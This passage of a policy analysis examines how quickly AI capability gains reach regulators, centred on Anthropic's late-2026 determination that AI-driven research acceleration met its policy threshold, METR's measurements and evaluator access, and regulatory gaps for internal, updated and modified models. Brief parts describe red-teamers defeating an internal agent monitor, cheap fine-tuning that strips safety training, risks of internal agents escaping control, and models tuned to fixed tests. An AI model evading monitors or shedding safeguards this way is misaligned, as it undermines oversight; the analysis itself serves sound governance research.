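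Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic had invited METR in. On 12 September, while the work was going on, Anthropic's chief executive publicly urged the industry to improve its models more slowly.

The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025. The ratio of the two rates would be 1 if progress had continued at its old pace.

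| Estimate | Speedup factor |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under METR's alternative methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's estimate with all developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| METR's calculation from the private August report | 1.97 |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration comes from an error in the starting point. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do. It matters which explanation is right, because at 1.4 Anthropic would be well short of its threshold.

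Mowshowitz calculates that adding unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Anthropic had given the 1.7 figure in an earlier system card, the document that describes a model's tests and risks.

If the uncertainty in METR's interval is approximately log-normal, the chance that the true factor exceeds 2 is roughly 40 to 50 percent, depending on how one handles the interval's longer upper side. On this evidence, an authority that acts at a probability of 20 percent would have declared the threshold met, but a company that waits for 90 percent would not have. The calculation covers only statistical error in one index, not the chance that the index itself is misleading. METR warned that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated and that the link to wider real-world ability is uncertain.

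### How much of the speedup comes from AI?

The policy also requires that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Other factors had probably contributed to the initial speedup in late 2025.

An 80 percent share easily satisfies the requirement about automation, but it makes the doubling harder to reach. According to Zinner, Anthropic has to compare its present pace with two baselines: the fastest extended progress it has observed without significant help from AI, and the pace it would expect today without that help. If other factors have also sped up progress, the second baseline is higher than the old rate.

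Suppose progress is running at 1.9 times its old pace and AI is responsible for 80 percent of the extra 0.9. Without AI, the other 20 percent, or 0.18, would remain, and Anthropic would be progressing at 1.18 times the old pace. The speedup from AI would then be 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6. For that speedup to reach 2 with AI's share unchanged, overall progress would have to run at about 2.7 times the old pace, which is just inside METR's interval. The 80 percent is a guess, and there are other ways to divide up an acceleration with several causes, but the choice of baseline could decide whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

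Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report, wrote on 6 November that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra argued that progress had been about twice as fast for a year, and that AI was probably the large majority of the reason it was still that fast. This argument compares the present pace with the old one. It is weaker against the second baseline, because Anthropic redacted the reasons for ruling out other causes.

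METR found that AI was not yet making highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. Researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions might come soon, and Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

### Three filings and two reports

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to describe its risks to investors in a prospectus. The company filed the first version on 26 October, three days before METR finished its work, and amended it twice within about two weeks. Zinner compared the three versions.

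In the October version, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November the company added that it had "in the past not identified" such an acceleration until afterwards, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Its February finding of steady progress fits this account of a missed acceleration.

On 5 November, METR published its assessment of the acceleration and its review of the August risk report. In the review, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the July models had been low. It also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed what it called the "early warning threshold", though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

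In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later, in the second amendment to its prospectus, the company stated that it had determined that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It also removed a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. The two documents are consistent because the system card concerns a single model and the amendment concerns the direction of the whole company.

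It is unclear what prompted the change. METR's findings, new internal forecasts and the legal risks of leaving something out of a prospectus could all have contributed. Anthropic wrote that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. Two days later, Zinner found no announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 15 July |
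|---|---|---|
| 15 July | Date as of which the August report describes Anthropic's models | 0 |
| 12 August | METR starts work at Anthropic | 28 |
| 14 August | News coverage of the August report | 30 |
| 26 October | First version of the prospectus | 103 |
| 29 October | METR finishes work at Anthropic | 106 |
| 2 November | First amendment: Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold | 110 |
| 5 November | METR publishes its two reports | 113 |
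| 10 November | Second amendment: Anthropic discloses its determination | 118 |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a pause on general releases | 138 |

### How long was the lag?

If Anthropic crossed the threshold by 15 July, at least 118 days passed before the public learned of it. Progress at the threshold is twice as fast as before, so those 118 days would have brought as much progress as 236 days at the old rate. In the policy's example, effective scale would have grown about fourfold in that time, rather than twofold.

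The evidence would have been available for most of this period. Anthropic's August report was out by day 30, and METR derived its estimate of 1.97 from figures in the private version. The remaining 88 days would then have been mainly a delay in deciding whether the threshold had been met and disclosing the decision. Better measurement might still have helped, since someone with a narrower interval than METR's could have settled the question sooner.

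A crossing between July and November would make the delay shorter. If it happened on 1 October, outsiders learned of it 40 days later, after as much progress as once took 80 days.

The third possibility, which matches Anthropic's own description, is that the company declared the threshold met before the doubling happened, because it expected the doubling to come. In that case, this part of the lag is negative. Nobody outside the company can calculate its length, because Anthropic did not say when it expects the doubling.

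| When progress reached double speed | Time until disclosure | Equivalent at the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| By 15 July | At least 118 days | At least 236 days |
| 1 October (invented date) | 40 days | 80 days |
| After 10 November | Negative, length unknown | – |

The published evidence suggests that the threshold had not been crossed by July. The researchers who had seen the most data leaned against a crossing by then, and METR's main estimate was still slightly below 2 in late October. If those researchers were wrong, the delay may have been 118 days, or longer if the threshold was crossed before 15 July.

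A declaration based on expectation can also be late. The policy's trigger is met when Anthropic observes or expects a doubling, so it applies from the day the company starts to expect one. If staff were already forecasting a doubling in August, the determination was about three months late, even if the doubling has yet to happen. Dated internal forecasts would show whether staff expected a doubling by then.

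None of these figures includes the time until the safeguards work.

### What changed after the determination?

Anthropic warned in the prospectus that it might "lose visibility" into processes that AI was speeding up, until no group of people could understand and control them. To address this, its policy now includes a plan, called "eyes on everything", to monitor its AI development more closely. The company plans to record critical development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, including AI systems.

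The determination cannot have led to another measure on the policy's list, the automated system for finding ways around the company's weapons filters. Anthropic had made that system a goal in February and met the goal in October, after comparing the system with the bug bounties it had run between April and September.

The most visible change was the pause on general releases, which Anthropic announced 20 days after the determination. The pause may reduce misuse by customers and give the safety teams more time, but by itself it does not slow the automated research inside the company that the threshold concerns. Researchers there can keep using an unreleased model to build its successor. In his essay of the same month, Amodei presented the company's voluntary steps alongside proposed principles for legislation that would also bind other developers.

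The July version of the policy was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December, so the company has met the threshold without tightening the commitments attached to it.

Even the mandatory external review may not apply yet. It is required only when a risk report covers a model that Anthropic considers to have crossed the automated-research threshold, and the company has declared the threshold met without naming such a model. On a literal reading, Anthropic could heavily redact its next regular risk report, due by about mid-February 2027, and still not be required to get a full external review. It may well arrange one anyway, as it did in the autumn. But a company that declares a threshold met early, based on what it expects, can end up with fewer duties than one that waits for a particular model to cross it.

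### What the redactions hide

The redactions affect the November determination more than they affect most of METR's findings. According to Bot Mutiny, METR listed the kinds of evidence it had seen but could not describe: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can see and dispute the benchmark estimate of 1.9, but they can't see the forecasts, even though Anthropic based its determination partly on what it expected from future models.

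The agreement with Anthropic allowed METR to disclose that the company had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it, so outsiders know roughly what is missing. METR acknowledged that the public still has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

Even an unredacted copy of the report would lack a conclusion on how Anthropic divides its computing power between improving its models and making them safe. METR had planned to check this, but Anthropic dropped the check midway. The answer would help show whether safety work is keeping up with the faster pace.

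Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepts that it required some redactions, but he wants Congress to obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary. Legislators could then see the forecasts without revealing them to competitors. Tests of released models, like those of Kinniment and colleagues, are a poor substitute because even a very good one cannot establish how fast a company's unreleased models are improving.

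Later events may also fail to show whether the November determination was correct, because Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. If its progress is running at 1.8 times the baseline a year from now, outsiders will not be able to tell whether the forecast was wrong or the acceleration is still to come.

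## Which gains in capability set off no duty?

Anthropic's policy required the company to keep asking whether AI had sped up its research, but no one has to ask a similar question about some other gains in capability. The lag may never end for a duty that begins when training reaches a certain size or when a company releases a model. Such a duty may never begin if the company keeps the model to itself or improves it after release, if users run it with more computation, or if another company modifies it.

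### Models that a company never releases

Anthropic was already using Model 2, the unreleased model in its August 2026 risk report, for a lot of internal work. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that researchers used it to write software and automate engineering. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, it scored 62.8 percent, against 50.3 percent for Claude Mythos 5, according to Mowshowitz. But on the company's general capability index it was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. A trigger based on general benchmarks could easily have missed the gain that mattered most for automated research.

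*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how the EU's rules, the California and New York laws and a proposed federal law treat internal deployment. It argues that internal deployment can be riskier than a public release in some ways. Internally, developers often use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. They may also let a model edit the company's code or start training runs, which no outside customer could do.

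The EU's rules for general-purpose models cover models that a provider places on the EU market, so it is unclear how far they apply to a model that never leaves its developer. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count some internal use as placing a model on the market, but the model must serve internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU.

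Someone could argue that a model like Model 2 is essential to Anthropic's products because it helps write their software. Anthropic could reply that its engineers could manage with released models, or that they do this work outside the EU. If the first argument succeeded, a company that had signed the Code of Practice would have to send the AI Office a model report once it began using a model this way. Otherwise, it might never have to send one. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

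Laws in California and New York require large developers to review their risk assessments when deciding whether to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. Kwon and Casper note that it could refer to the length of use, the amount of use or how much the company relies on the results. California may well have received some information about Model 2 through its confidential summaries of internal risks, but the summaries leave out the underlying test data, and the state has no independent way to check them.

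Internal models can also change gradually, without the numbered versions that customers expect. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily in February while connecting it to more tools. By March the system may be much more capable, but the company may have judged each change too small to report.

Regulators also often need to know about a model before they can demand information about it. The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would let the government request a developer's code, training data and model weights. But the government would have to know which developer to ask, and the bill's ban on deploying a model without complying applies only when the model leaves the developer's custody. New York's law partly solves this problem by making large developers register with the state every two years. The register will identify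 the companies but not the models they use internally.

#### Triggers for internal use

Kwon and Casper describe two kinds of trigger that would not depend on a release. One is a functional trigger, which depends on what the model does. A duty could begin when a company relies on a model for consequential work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure or runs it with reduced safeguards. Model 2 would probably have met such a test soon after Anthropic's researchers started relying on it. But regulators would mostly have to rely on the company's own account of how its staff use a model.

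A mechanical trigger depends on a measurable quantity, such as the total computation a company has used to run a model. Such a trigger is harder to dispute but may not match the risk. Suppose the limit is 10^25 operations and a model has a trillion parameters. In a standard design, the model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), so it reaches the limit after 10^25 / (2 × 10^12), or 5 trillion tokens. A company that processes 100 billion tokens a day would reach the limit in 50 days. An equally capable model with a tenth of the parameters would take 500 days at the same rate.

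Either trigger could interfere with ordinary research. A developer may have dozens of experimental versions in use at once, most of which will never do anything important. Reassessing 50 versions every month would take 600 assessments a year. METR's tests of a single model take at least one or two weeks, so even at one week each, the developer would need about twelve testing teams working all year. Companies also worry that detailed reports could leak trade secrets. Kwon and Casper reply that developers already have safety procedures for comparable public models and could apply them internally. That would be more practical for a few heavily used models than for every experiment.

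### Updates after release

A developer can change a product that millions of people use without changing its name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects how a deployed system behaves towards users, without a corresponding public disclosure. The developer may have retrained the model, or left the weights alone and changed the standing instructions, the safety filters, the available tools or the computation allowed for each answer.

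Abraham and Bucknall scored how well outsiders can follow such changes at nine companies that offer access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. They used 29 questions, worth up to 37 points, and also scored seven hosting services on a shorter list. One person scored them using public documents and ordinary access to the models, and a co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores. They used archived web pages to help reconstruct what the companies had published up to a year earlier.

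The nine developers scored 16.4 points on average, or 44 percent. OpenAI came first with 23 points and Meta last with 8. Most of the developers publish a lot about safety, but outsiders can rarely connect what they publish to the model they are using.

| What outsiders can find | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Dated or numbered model versions | 9 |
| Release notes or a changelog | 8 |
| Safety results in numbers | 7 |
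| Release notes that flag safety-relevant changes | 2 |
| A list of which version each general model name currently refers to | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that identifies the exact version tested | 1 (Anthropic, in part) |
| A way to confirm that the version in use is the version tested | 0 |

OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5, for example, reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers can choose a dated version, such as the one from 7 August 2025, but the document doesn't identify which dated version produced the results. DeepSeek's release notes list ten releases in nineteen months under the same name, "deepseek-chat". A customer who relied on the name alone would not have noticed the updates.

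Companies could make changes to their models easier to track. The hosting service Replicate labels each version with a code calculated from its contents, so an evaluator can later confirm that the version in use is the one tested. But the terms of service of six of the nine developers ban benchmarking or could be read as restricting it, which discourages outsiders from looking for changes.

The scores measure disclosure, so they can't be used to tell how often companies make silent updates or how much ability the updates add. Many of these updates probably make a model cheaper, more polite or safer. There is stronger evidence that if an update did add a dangerous ability, outsiders would have little chance of learning about it from the public record.

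#### What counts as a material change?

EU law covers updates in part. The European Commission treats all of a provider's later work on the result of one large pre-training run as work on the same model. The provider of a model with systemic risk must therefore keep assessing it through every update, including updates to unreleased versions. But the provider doesn't have to notify the Commission again when it updates a model the Commission already knows about. Under the Code of Practice, a provider must also update its model report when the model changes materially after release, for example by gaining access to more tools, but the provider decides what is material. California requires transparency reports for substantially modified models too, but each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides what is substantial.

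A series of small updates can avoid a rule that applies only to material changes. Suppose a company considers a gain of 10 percent material and makes ten updates that each add 4 percent. If it compares each version with the one before, no update counts as material, although the model ends up 48 percent more capable (1.04^10 ≈ 1.48). If it compares each version with the last one it fully evaluated, the third update counts because the total gain is then about 12 percent (1.04^3 ≈ 1.12). The rule therefore needs to specify the baseline as well as the size of the gain.

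Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing the vague standard with three triggers, each with its own duty:

- A capability trigger would require a full new evaluation if a model improved by more than a set amount on a group of benchmarks, refused significantly fewer or more requests in a fixed safety test, or gained a new dangerous ability.
- A drift trigger would require updated documentation if the model's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts changed by more than a set amount.
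- A component trigger would require the company to log and disclose, within a fixed period, any change to parts such as instructions, filters, tools or computing budgets.

The numbers in their proposal are only illustrations. A trigger that is too sensitive would produce many false alarms. A daily drift test with a 1 percent false alarm rate would flag an unchanged model three or four times a year. If each of the nine developers changed one component every working day, a component trigger would send regulators about 2,250 notices a year, and the few that mattered could easily go unread. Companies could also tune their models to the fixed tests while behaviour changed elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests or keeping some of them secret, but expect this only to reduce the problem.

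Separating the duties would at least limit the work, since a company could record a new filter in a line or two and run the full evaluation only for a real gain in capability. The component trigger would be the easiest to apply, because a company knows when it has changed a filter but has to test whether a capability has changed.

### More computation and better tools

A model can become more capable even if its developer changes nothing. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes how users can get more from a model by letting it reason for longer, sampling many answers or putting it in a scaffold with memory and tools. None of this adds to training compute. With heavy use of computation after training, a model trained with 10^24 operations may reach an ability that would require 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass. The smaller training run is a tenth of the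 EU's threshold, and the larger one is ten times it.

Repeated attempts show how the gain arises. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 5 percent chance of success on each try, its chance of succeeding at least once is about 40 percent after 10 tries and 92 percent after 50. Repeated tries only help if someone can tell which answer is right. A program can check whether an attack on a computer worked, for instance, but a plan for a new weapon is much harder to check without building the weapon. A model also tends to repeat its mistakes, so the real gain is usually smaller.

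Better tools and a little extra training can improve a model as much as a large increase in training compute would. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites work by Davidson and colleagues that measures such improvements by the extra training compute needed to match them. Most of the techniques studied raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. By that measure, a model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations, well below the EU's threshold of 10^25, could perform like one above it.

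When providers count the computation used to train a model, the European Commission wants them to include what they spent generating private training data, even for samples they throw away. If a provider has a model produce 100 answers and trains on the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts, but none of it counts when a user has the same model produce 100 answers and keeps the best one. The Commission also lets providers leave out the computation used to train a "parent" model whose abilities they pass on to a smaller model, a technique called distillation.

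As Ansari notes, the training-compute thresholds in the EU and elsewhere don't count computation at the time of use, but other EU rules cover some of the resulting gains in capability. Kwon and Casper point out that an increase in such computation can require a new model report under the Code of Practice. The Commission could also designate a smaller model that performs unusually well. In both cases someone first has to notice the improvement, and a provider may not know what scaffolds its customers have built.

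#### Twenty ways to govern the use of models

Ansari proposes shifting attention from the training run to each use of a model, and assesses twenty mechanisms for this. Six monitor use, seven verify that the records are true, and seven restrict what a model can do. Fifteen of the twenty rely on technology that large AI companies already sell. These companies count the tokens in each request, including those a model uses for reasoning. They can also identify the account that sent it, limit that account's rate of use or shut it off.

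The other mechanisms need more work. Ansari expects that within two or three years providers could run models in secure hardware that certifies which model produced an answer. Mathematical proofs of the same thing may take five to ten years. Measuring the energy each request uses is only speculative as a governance tool. A second person independently rated seven of the mechanisms and gave five of them exactly the same rating, which is reassuring, but the remaining thirteen had only one rater.

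"Ready" here means only that the technology exists. It may not withstand cheating, and none of the mechanisms is adequate if the organisation running the model has the resources of a state and wants to deceive the regulator. Ansari's ratings also apply only to commercial services. When someone runs a compressed model on a home computer, there is no provider to count the tokens.

Token counts are probably the most useful of these tools for a legal trigger because companies already keep them for billing. But a large total may be a poor measure of danger. A law firm that summarises a million contracts may use far more tokens than a criminal who runs one long cyberattack. Computation per task would be a better guide to ability, but a provider can't always tell where one task ends and another begins, especially if a user divides the work among several accounts. More detailed monitoring would help,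 but it would also expose users' private work, which is a stronger objection here than it is to counting the operations in a training run.

### Models that other companies modify

Many companies build on models they didn't train. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another provider's model becomes a provider itself only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission checks whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. In its FAQ, the Commission describes cases where a modifier becomes a provider as exceptional.

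If a company goes over this limit with a model that already has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new version has high-impact capabilities. The company must then notify the Commission under the same two-week rule as the original provider. It therefore has to track its own training compute and know how much the original provider used. If it can't find out or estimate that figure, it must instead use a limit of a third of the EU's general threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

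Suppose the original developer used 6 × 10^25 operations to train a model. A modifier that knows this figure becomes a provider if its changes use more than 2 × 10^25 operations. For a modifier that doesn't know it, the limit is about 3.3 × 10^24. Most fine-tuning uses far less than either limit. In the work that Williams and colleagues cite, fine-tuning typically used less than 1 percent of the compute of the original training. For this model, 1 percent is 6 × 10^23 operations, which is less than a fifth of the lower limit.

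Cheap changes can still matter a great deal. Williams and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers removed a model's safety training at low cost while keeping most of its abilities. In one, researchers secretly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's service to follow harmful instructions. In another, researchers found that harmless training data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. A company may therefore make a model more dangerous without realising it, and then neither that company nor the original developer has a reason to tell anyone.

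The one-third compute threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could perhaps treat a modification that used less compute as significant if it clearly changed the risk. If it doesn't, the main remaining duty under the rules for general-purpose models is the original provider's continuing duty to assess its model. That provider may notice a dangerous modification if customers fine-tune the model on its servers, but usually won't if they have downloaded the weights. In California, most modifiers have too little revenue to face the heavier duties.

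Lowering the threshold for everyone would cover an enormous number of companies and individuals. Williams and colleagues report that the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. If 1 percent had to register, regulators would receive over 9,000 filings. Small companies would struggle most with the costs, and some might stop modifying models or ignore the rules. Williams and colleagues also found surprisingly few verified cases of harm from modified models, although it is hard to prove that a particular modification caused harm.

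One proposal is to start by issuing voluntary guidance and requiring original developers to plan for likely modifications. If harm continues, regulators could add a narrow duty for those who modify models the law already covers. It would apply to modifiers who knowingly make a significant change to a model's safeguards, or who have another reason to think they have created an unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the original developer. These modifiers would have to register and show either that the risk had not risen too far or that they had reduced it.

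This trigger would cover dangerous changes that fall below the compute limit, without requiring a report for every customer-service chatbot. Part of it still depends on what the modifier believes about the risk, which a regulator may find hard to prove. Someone who removes safeguards to commit a crime is also unlikely to register, so in that case the duty would mainly give the authorities another legal ground to act once they had found the modified model.

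## Can independent monitoring shorten the lag?

Many capability gains set off no duty because only the developer can see them. An external evaluator with regular access to the developer's models and data could notice such a gain sooner, which would shorten the detection delay. The evaluator could also tell the developer that the evidence already meets a trigger, which would make it harder to put off a determination. If the evaluator may publish without the developer's consent, the disclosure delay shrinks too. Monitoring shortens the activation delay least, because the developer still has to build the safeguards.

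Outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information about it and little time, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), who propose a common vocabulary for evaluators' access. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means.

### Four kinds of monitoring

The simplest kind of independent monitoring is one-off testing before release. METR's *Updates* lists tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and of Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Such a test can find a dangerous ability before customers get the model, but the developer may already be using the model internally by then, and the test doesn't cover later updates to the model. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before deployment is not an adequate framework for managing AI risk.

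An evaluator can also review a company's own risk report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes one such review. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted versions of the report, a critical review by one of its own teams, and the evidence it had used to conclude that Claude Opus 4 had not passed an autonomy threshold. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions that the report's argument depended on, then followed up in writing and in interviews.

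The exchange improved the report before the public saw it. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones. METR also found the redactions reasonable on balance, and Anthropic published some extra detail at METR's suggestion.

However, a reviewer of a finished report works mainly with evidence that the company selected and that describes its models at an earlier date. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report from August, which described the company's models as of 15 July. The review was published on 20 October, 97 days after that date.

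Standing access avoids much of this wait because the evaluators work inside the company for months, see evidence as it appears and can ask for more. They don't need the company to write a report or plan a release first, so they can also follow models that it never releases.

Public inspectors may see the same things as monitors hired by a company, but the law gives them access and the company can't dismiss them. They may, however, need legal grounds to start an inspection. Bank examiners are the usual comparison, and the closest equivalent for AI is the EU's AI Office, which has the power to evaluate models.

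A simple formula shows how much the timing matters. Suppose evaluators look at the evidence every T days and need r days after each look to publish. If a model is equally likely to cross a threshold on any day, and the evaluators always recognise the crossing at their next look, the average time from crossing to publication is

T/2 + r

If a report comes out every six months and its review takes as long as the one in October, this is 182/2 + 97, or 188 days. The table compares that with two hypothetical cases of standing access. The last column assumes that ability doubles every 3.6 months, the recent rate for time horizons.

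| Monitoring | Days between looks | Days from look to publication | Average delay in days | Growth in ability during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of a six-monthly report | 182 | 97 | 188 | 3.3 times |
| Standing access, quick publication | 14 | 30 | 37 | 1.3 times |
| Standing access, slow publication | 14 | 90 | 97 | 1.9 times |

Slow publication removes much of the benefit of standing access. If the company takes two extra months to approve each text, the average delay rises from 37 days to 97, even though the evaluators notice the crossing just as early.

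### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Anthropic instead wants outsiders to see the information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

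Six people from METR, a third-party evaluator, have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, the effort to make AI act as people intend.

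Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged communications and details of its models' internal design, or architecture. It says it withholds architectural details because METR also works with competitors, a leak would do a lot of harm, and the details rarely matter for assessing risk. When they do matter, staff can share them with explicit internal approval. The six work under an enforceable contract, and the rest of METR is walled off from their work, including researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

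The exclusion could matter more for the automated-research threshold than for others, because an evaluator may need to know how the models' design has changed to judge how fast algorithms are improving. METR could probably measure the overall pace without that information, but would find it harder to work out the causes.

Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers, and only METR is in the third so far.

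| Tier | What evaluators see | Conditions for publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What Anthropic decides a narrow investigation needs | Anthropic must approve |
| 2 | More than in tier 1 | No approval; Anthropic can require redactions in set categories, and evaluators can comment on them |
| 3 | Roughly what an employee sees, including training and safeguards in operation | Much the same as in tier 2 |

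Anthropic can't veto METR's publications, but it has the final say on whether information falls into a category it may redact. METR can state publicly what access it had and whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. METR's right to object gives Anthropic a reason not to stretch the categories, but when the two disagree, readers can't see the redacted information to check who is right.

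These terms are better than earlier ones. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues or redacted any part of it, although it did neither. But METR notes that Anthropic could still redact any non-public information in METR's assessment of AI-driven acceleration, which came out three weeks after the announcement. The narrower categories have therefore had little public testing, and outsiders cannot yet say whether they would have let through the evidence that Anthropic withheld in November.

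It is less clear who can end the arrangement. Neither 春夏冬 nor Сизов mentions an end date or a rule for termination. Anthropic describes the access as voluntary and no law requires it, so the company can presumably let the contract lapse, even if it must honour the terms until then.

Other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. 春夏冬 reports that SecureBio received an unredacted copy of the February report and 110 pages of extra material for its pilot review, and that Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. Anthropic may widen SecureBio's access after the current review. It also works with the consulting firm Accenture and is in early talks with several organisations, including Hugging Face.

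### What other developers and governments allow

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's pledge to give evaluators employee-level access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, METR, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but finds that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase and presents them as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House accord.

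OpenAI had already allowed some short, deep investigations. One person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March. An exercise like this can show that a safeguard doesn't work, so it is relevant to the activation delay as well as to detection. But it can't reveal capabilities that appear after the investigators' access ends.

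Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR pilot early in 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk, from 16 February to 16 March, that AI agents inside these companies might escape their developers' control. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and examine non-public evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company, which could approve what non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over the rest.

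The pilot went further than Google DeepMind's own framework requires, because it covered internal models and didn't depend on a release. But it was temporary, and would not have covered a capability that appeared on 17 March.

Government institutes have mostly relied on companies' cooperation as well. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. It and its British counterpart, now the AI Security Institute, jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 later that year. Governments, unlike nonprofits, can bring classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks to such tests. But an institute with only a voluntary agreement can't make a company test sooner or act on the results.

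The EU's AI Office can inspect a model without the company's agreement, but it buys some of the expertise it needs from outside. METR, a private evaluator, has a contract to help the Office with methods for assessing loss of control over AI, and also receives funding from Britain's AI Security Institute. Public inspectors and private evaluators therefore rely partly on the same few specialists and could share the same blind spots.

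### The White House accord and Amodei's proposals

On 29 September 2026, six AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists four layers, including internal monitoring as a separate layer, and reports that the accord leaves room for later federal legislation.

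A company that breaks the "morally binding" accord risks its reputation and the president's goodwill but faces no legal penalty. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The White House added deadlines on 3 December, when it announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

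The companies therefore have four weeks to hire auditors, who will then be in place for up to a month before the standards exist. The first auditors may have to help decide what they are auditing. A company that picks its auditor before the standards appear can choose one that will argue for weak standards, though it can't choose one that it expects to interpret the standards leniently.

An audit of internal controls might also do little to shorten the lag if, like Anthropic's yearly compliance review, it checks procedure rather than substance. To shorten the determination delay, the standards would have to require auditors to examine the evidence behind decisions about whether a model has reached a threshold, including decisions that it is still below one.

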